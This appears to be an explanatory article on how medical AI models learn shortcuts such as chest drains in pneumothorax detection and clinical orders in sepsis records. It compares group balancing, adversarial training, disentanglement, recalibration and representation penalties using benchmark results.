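
### Balancing the groups

If developers know which films show a drain, they can give more weight to unusual patients, such as those with a pneumothorax but no drain, so that drains are equally common in the weighted data among patients with and without a pneumothorax. Films are grouped by whether they show a drain and whether the patient has a pneumothorax. Each film's weight is the number of films its group would contain if drains and disease were unrelated, divided by the number the group actually contains.

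| Group in the archive | Films | Weight per film | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 800 | 0.11 | 89 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 200 | 4.56 | 911 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 90 | 8.90 | 801 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 8,910 | 0.92 | 8,199 |

After weighting, 10% of patients have a pneumothorax whether or not they have a drain, so detecting the drain no longer lowers the loss. Every film is kept, but 90 films now count as 801. If the label missed some remaining air around the lung in a few of those 90 patients, each of those errors counts almost nine times.

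Developers can get a similar effect by oversampling, which means showing the network the rare films more often. Another method, group distributionally robust optimization, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest average loss.

### Removing the artifact from the network's representation

Networks turn each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, before giving an answer. Adversarial training tries to remove the artifact from that list. A second classifier tries to detect the drain from the representation, while the main network is trained to make it fail:

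training loss = disease loss − λ × drain-detection loss

The number λ sets how strongly the network is penalized for leaving the drain detectable.

Disentanglement instead splits the representation into two parts, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the artifact, and penalizes statistical dependence between them. Developers can measure this dependence with distance correlation, which checks whether images that are far apart in one part are also far apart in the other, or with mutual information, which measures how much information one part contains about the other. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the distributions of the two parts.

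Müller and Berens compared these methods in a benchmark published in February 2026. The three tasks were sorting handwritten digits into low and high, where the artifact was line thickness; detecting fluid around the lungs on CheXpert films, where it was the patient's sex; and detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, where it was an artificial image filter. In training, 95% of the images followed a built-in pattern linking the artifact to the label. For the chest films, these were images of women without fluid or men with it.

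In the hardest test, 95% of the images were of the kinds that had been rare in training. The table shows AUROCs on that test. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the numbers used to detect fluid, where 50% is chance.

| Method | Digits | Fluid | Drusen | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Oversampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
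| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Adversarial + oversampling | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation + oversampling | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Mutual information + oversampling | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy + oversampling | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

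Mutual information performed best on its own, and distance correlation did equally well when combined with oversampling. Müller and Berens favor the combination because it trains much faster, taking 3 minutes on the chest films instead of 52. They conclude that the combination beats oversampling alone, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the eye scans. On the chest films, the difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

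Most of these methods did not make the network worse on ordinary patients. On the original chest test set, maximum mean discrepancy alone lowered the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.74, but oversampling, mutual information, and distance correlation with oversampling each raised it to 0.88. The patient's sex was still partly detectable after oversampling, so a network can stop relying on an artifact while retaining some information about it.

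The benefit depended on how strongly the artifact was linked to the class. For digits and eye scans, the methods helped little until about 90% or more of the training images with the artifact belonged to the matching class. For chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

None of the three artifacts was a treatment trace, and each task had only one artifact. For chest drains, the closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose coding agent combined group balancing with adversarial training. The archive had no drain labels, so the agent first trained a drain detector on a small public dataset. The correlation between drains and the pneumothorax model's output then fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The AUROC for patients without drains rose in all five test collections, for example from 0.873 to 0.963 in VinDr-CXR.

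### An earlier approach: borrowing features from another diagnosis

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tried to prevent the network from learning the shortcut. They first trained it to detect pneumonia on X-rays where pneumonia was unrelated to the suspected shortcut. They then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer to detect heart failure.

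In one experiment, every heart failure patient in the training data was at least 63, and every patient without heart failure was younger. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.66 on test patients whose age was unrelated to heart failure. The borrowed features raised it to 0.84. The test set had only 111 patients, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap slightly.

The study included one treatment trace, pacemakers, which a network could detect with an AUROC of 0.97. Training on data in which pacemakers perfectly predicted heart failure did not lower the test score. But only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

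The method also needs a suitable first diagnosis. When Jabbour and colleagues made pneumonia correlate strongly with an easily detected blur in the images, most of the method's benefit disappeared. Freezing a large general network is not enough to prevent shortcuts either. In experiments by Kina and Petersen, new final layers trained on top of the frozen network MedSigLIP still learned to use chest drains as a shortcut.

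### Calibrating by shortcut group

Kina and Petersen's own proposal, from September 2026, corrects the scores and leaves the representation alone. Ordinary training fits drained and undrained patients to their different rates of disease, so they rescale both groups to the same rate. In odds, their formula is:

new odds = old odds × (odds at the chosen common rate ÷ odds in the patient's group)

In the archive, a patient with a faint lung edge gets a score of 31% without a drain and 99% with one. Across the archive, the odds of disease are 200 to 8,910 without a drain and 800 to 90 with one. If 10% is chosen as the common disease rate, the formula changes both scores to 69%, the score based on the lung alone.

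Real scores are seldom this well behaved, so Kina and Petersen fit the correction to data:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Split a separate set of films by whether they show a drain.
3. Within each group, weight the films so that cases and non-cases count equally.
4. Fit a curve for each group that turns the model's score into a probability.
5. For a new patient, use the curve for that patient's group.

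They tested this on chest X-rays from the CheXpert and SIIM-ACR collections, using training sets in which 75% of pneumothorax patients had a drain. The table gives AUROCs for CheXpert. Typical pairs compare patients who have both pneumothorax and a drain with patients who have neither, and atypical pairs compare patients who have pneumothorax but no drain with patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax.

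| Network | Typical pairs, before | Typical pairs, after | Atypical pairs, before | Atypical pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, fully trained | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, frozen | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, frozen | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

To compare methods, the researchers took the harmonic mean of the two AUROCs, which is low if either one is low. For DenseNet, recalibration raised this mean from 0.37 to 0.73, compared with 0.56 for retraining only the last layer on balanced data. Recalibration also outperformed two methods that remove drain information from the representation and one that gives extra weight to difficult examples. On SIIM-ACR, it outperformed a method that needs the disease marked in the image.

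After the correction, the two frozen networks had clearly higher AUROCs on the atypical pairs than on the typical ones. The correction may have made scores too low for patients with drains. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 25 test films for each combination of drain and disease.

The scores also never compare two undrained patients, because both kinds of pair include a drained one. That comparison matters most in an emergency department, where almost nobody in the queue has a drain yet. If the fitted curve always rises, recalibration cannot change how undrained patients rank against each other. It can move more of them above a fixed alarm threshold, but a hospital could do the same by lowering the threshold.

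Recalibration also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, and a mistake can be worse than no correction. If a detector wrongly reports a drain in the untreated patient with the faint lung edge, the formula lowers the score from 31% to 0.6%. Kina and Petersen offer a second method that needs drain labels only during training. It penalizes the model when the average score differs between drained and undrained patients with the same diagnosis. It also outperformed the older methods on CheXpert.

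A hospital would probably have to refit the curves on its own patients. In Kina and Petersen's example, a model was overconfident for drained patients and underconfident for undrained ones. But Pedersen and colleagues found that a pneumothorax classifier built on MedCLIP was overconfident in both groups. Their drain labels were poor, and they did not equalize disease rates, so the two results may not conflict. The results still suggest that correcting for the drain alone may leave other errors in the probabilities.

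### Does removing information have to do harm?

Kina and Petersen argue that removing the artifact from the representation has two basic drawbacks. It cannot be used with a frozen network, and it discards information that may help with the diagnosis.

The second objection is strong when the training data are unbalanced. In the archive, pneumothorax status alone predicts, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether a patient has a drain. A representation with no information about the drain would therefore have to exclude information about the pneumothorax too. Balancing the groups removes this conflict because pneumothorax then no longer predicts a drain. Developers can also require only that the drain be undetectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

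The February benchmark mostly fits this explanation. For fluid around the lungs, adding oversampling raised the AUROC of the distance-correlation method from 0.49 to 0.85 and of adversarial training from 0.64 to 0.72. The mutual-information method is an exception, since it reached 0.85 without oversampling. So removing the shortcut can discard useful information, but it doesn't always.

The objection about frozen networks applies to methods that have to retrain the whole network. Developers can still stop the final layer from using an artifact that remains in the representation without retraining the rest of the network, as an experiment from November 2026 did.

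### When every case has a drain

Balancing and recalibration both need some patients who have the disease without the artifact, or the artifact without the disease. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* tested what developers can do when the training set has no such patients. It used 1,152 CheXpert films, of which 576 showed both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 showed neither. Reweighting cannot separate the pneumothorax from the drain in this set, because there are no films with only one of them to give more weight.

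The researchers used a frozen network, RAD-DINO, that represents each film as 768 numbers, and trained a final layer that computes a weighted sum of them. They then looked for the direction in which these numbers change when a drain is present. If w is the list of weights and v is that direction, the basic version of the method minimizes:

disease loss + λ × (w · v)²

The penalty is zero when moving along the drain direction does not change the score. The representation still encodes the drain, but the final layer learns not to use that information.

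An automated agent helped find the direction. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the representation into a small number of active features out of 12,288. They kept the 120 features most closely associated with pneumothorax in the training films. For each feature, they showed the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five films with the strongest response, and it rated how likely the feature was to be spurious.

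The researchers told one version of the agent that drains were the problem, and it selected 24 features. They asked another only to find cues that are not evidence of pneumothorax, and it selected 38, including drains, ECG leads, text and image borders. They used the selected features to rank 600 other films by how strongly they showed the suspected artifacts. They then paired films with the same diagnosis from opposite ends of the ranking and calculated the direction from the differences within each pair. Using up to eight directions worked better than using one.

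The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of drain and disease. It was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. With the agents' directions, some versions of the penalty matched or exceeded 56.0%.

This result is promising for a training set with no counterexamples, but the procedure still needed drain labels, which a hospital unaware of the drain problem would not have. The 600 films used to find the direction were balanced by drain and disease, which required labels for both. The researchers also chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 labeled validation films.

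The scores are also too low for clinical use. Each test group had 25 films, so the balanced model's 56% in its worst group is about 14 films read correctly. If a method got only one or two more right, that would not show it is better than balancing.

If developers also train the rest of the network, the penalty can miss the artifact. In the same paper's experiments with bird photographs, the network began to represent the background along a new direction that the penalty did not cover. Recalculating the direction every 50 to 100 training steps largely solved this. Some versions of the penalty also erased the background from the final layer's input, although they were meant only to stop the model from using it.

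### Dropping orders and treatments from patient records

A lower test score after deleting a column from a hospital record can mean that the model lost useful information or only that it lost a shortcut. In one example from *LeakBench* (2026), a model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.444 with information recorded after admission and 0.242 without it. Deleting those columns loses no usable information in practice, because a model making predictions at admission would not have them.

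The drop can also be almost the same across models. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared ten models on health survey data. Removing two answers that reflected an existing diagnosis lowered the AUROC of every model by about 0.05, from 0.89 to 0.84. The lower figure is the more realistic estimate for screening people who have no diagnosis.

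Deleting an order that is already in the record when the model runs discards information the model could have used. Yang and colleagues accept that such signals can improve prediction, but ask developers to say what the resulting model can do. The redesigned Epic sepsis model does not show how much deleting such orders reduces accuracy, because the company changed several other things at the same time.

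Deleting the orders may also remove less information about staff suspicion than developers expect. In the earlier example, staff worry about 70% of patients developing sepsis and 10% of the rest, and mostly order lactate tests for those they worry about. The order alone predicts sepsis with an AUROC of 0.755. Suppose developers delete it, but nurses also take extra vital signs for 80% of the patients who worry staff and 10% of the others. Extra readings then occur in 59% of sepsis patients and 17% of the rest. They predict sepsis with an AUROC of 0.71, so most of the information about staff suspicion is still available to the model.

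Developers could keep one set of vital signs every four hours, which would hide the extra readings but could miss a sudden deterioration. Even then, a continuous pressure signal may show when staff drew blood.

Written notes are harder to clean. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that notes can mention a decision before staff carry it out. Filtering by time or removing obvious words will not catch every hint. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) describes a system that finds revealing words by measuring their influence on predictions, then replaces them with a mask symbol before training. But the paper warns that the symbols may themselves become predictive. If staff write such words mainly about patients who are about to go home, a model could predict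 discharge from the number of masks.

Clinicians' suspicion can also remain in the label. Yang and colleagues note that removing obvious actions from the inputs does not address how the outcome was defined. If a patient counts as having sepsis only after staff order a culture and give antibiotics, a model trained without orders as inputs still learns to predict those decisions.

Removing treatments requires more care than removing orders because treatments change the patient's other measurements. If developers delete norepinephrine from the record, the drug's effect on blood pressure is still in the data, but the model can no longer account for it. A doctor also can't interpret the resulting prediction as the patient's risk without the drug.

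### When to keep a treatment trace

A treatment trace is useful when the model will assess patients who are already being treated. In intensive care, for example, a model that predicts whether a patient on norepinephrine will get worse should use the current dose and how it has changed. Staff already know that these patients are ill, so the model's task is to distinguish those who are recovering from those who are not.

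The same applies on a surgical ward where staff use X-rays to check whether a drained lung has expanded. Suppose 90% of the drained patients there still have air around the lung, as in the archive. For a drained patient with a faint lung edge, the original score of 99% is correct, and the recalibrated score of 69% is too low. If the disease is as common in the emergency department as in the archive, 69% would be the better score there for a patient with the same faint lung edge and no drain.

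A hospital could therefore use one network with a different calibration for each setting. But it would still have to test the ward version among drained patients, comparing those who have air around the lung with those who do not. Zhao and colleagues' model, for example, missed a larger share of drained cases than undrained ones after it was trained to ignore drains. The agent's usage instructions recommend the model for emergency triage and for checking patients after a catheter placement, before anyone inserts a drain, and say it has not been validated for patients who already have a drain.
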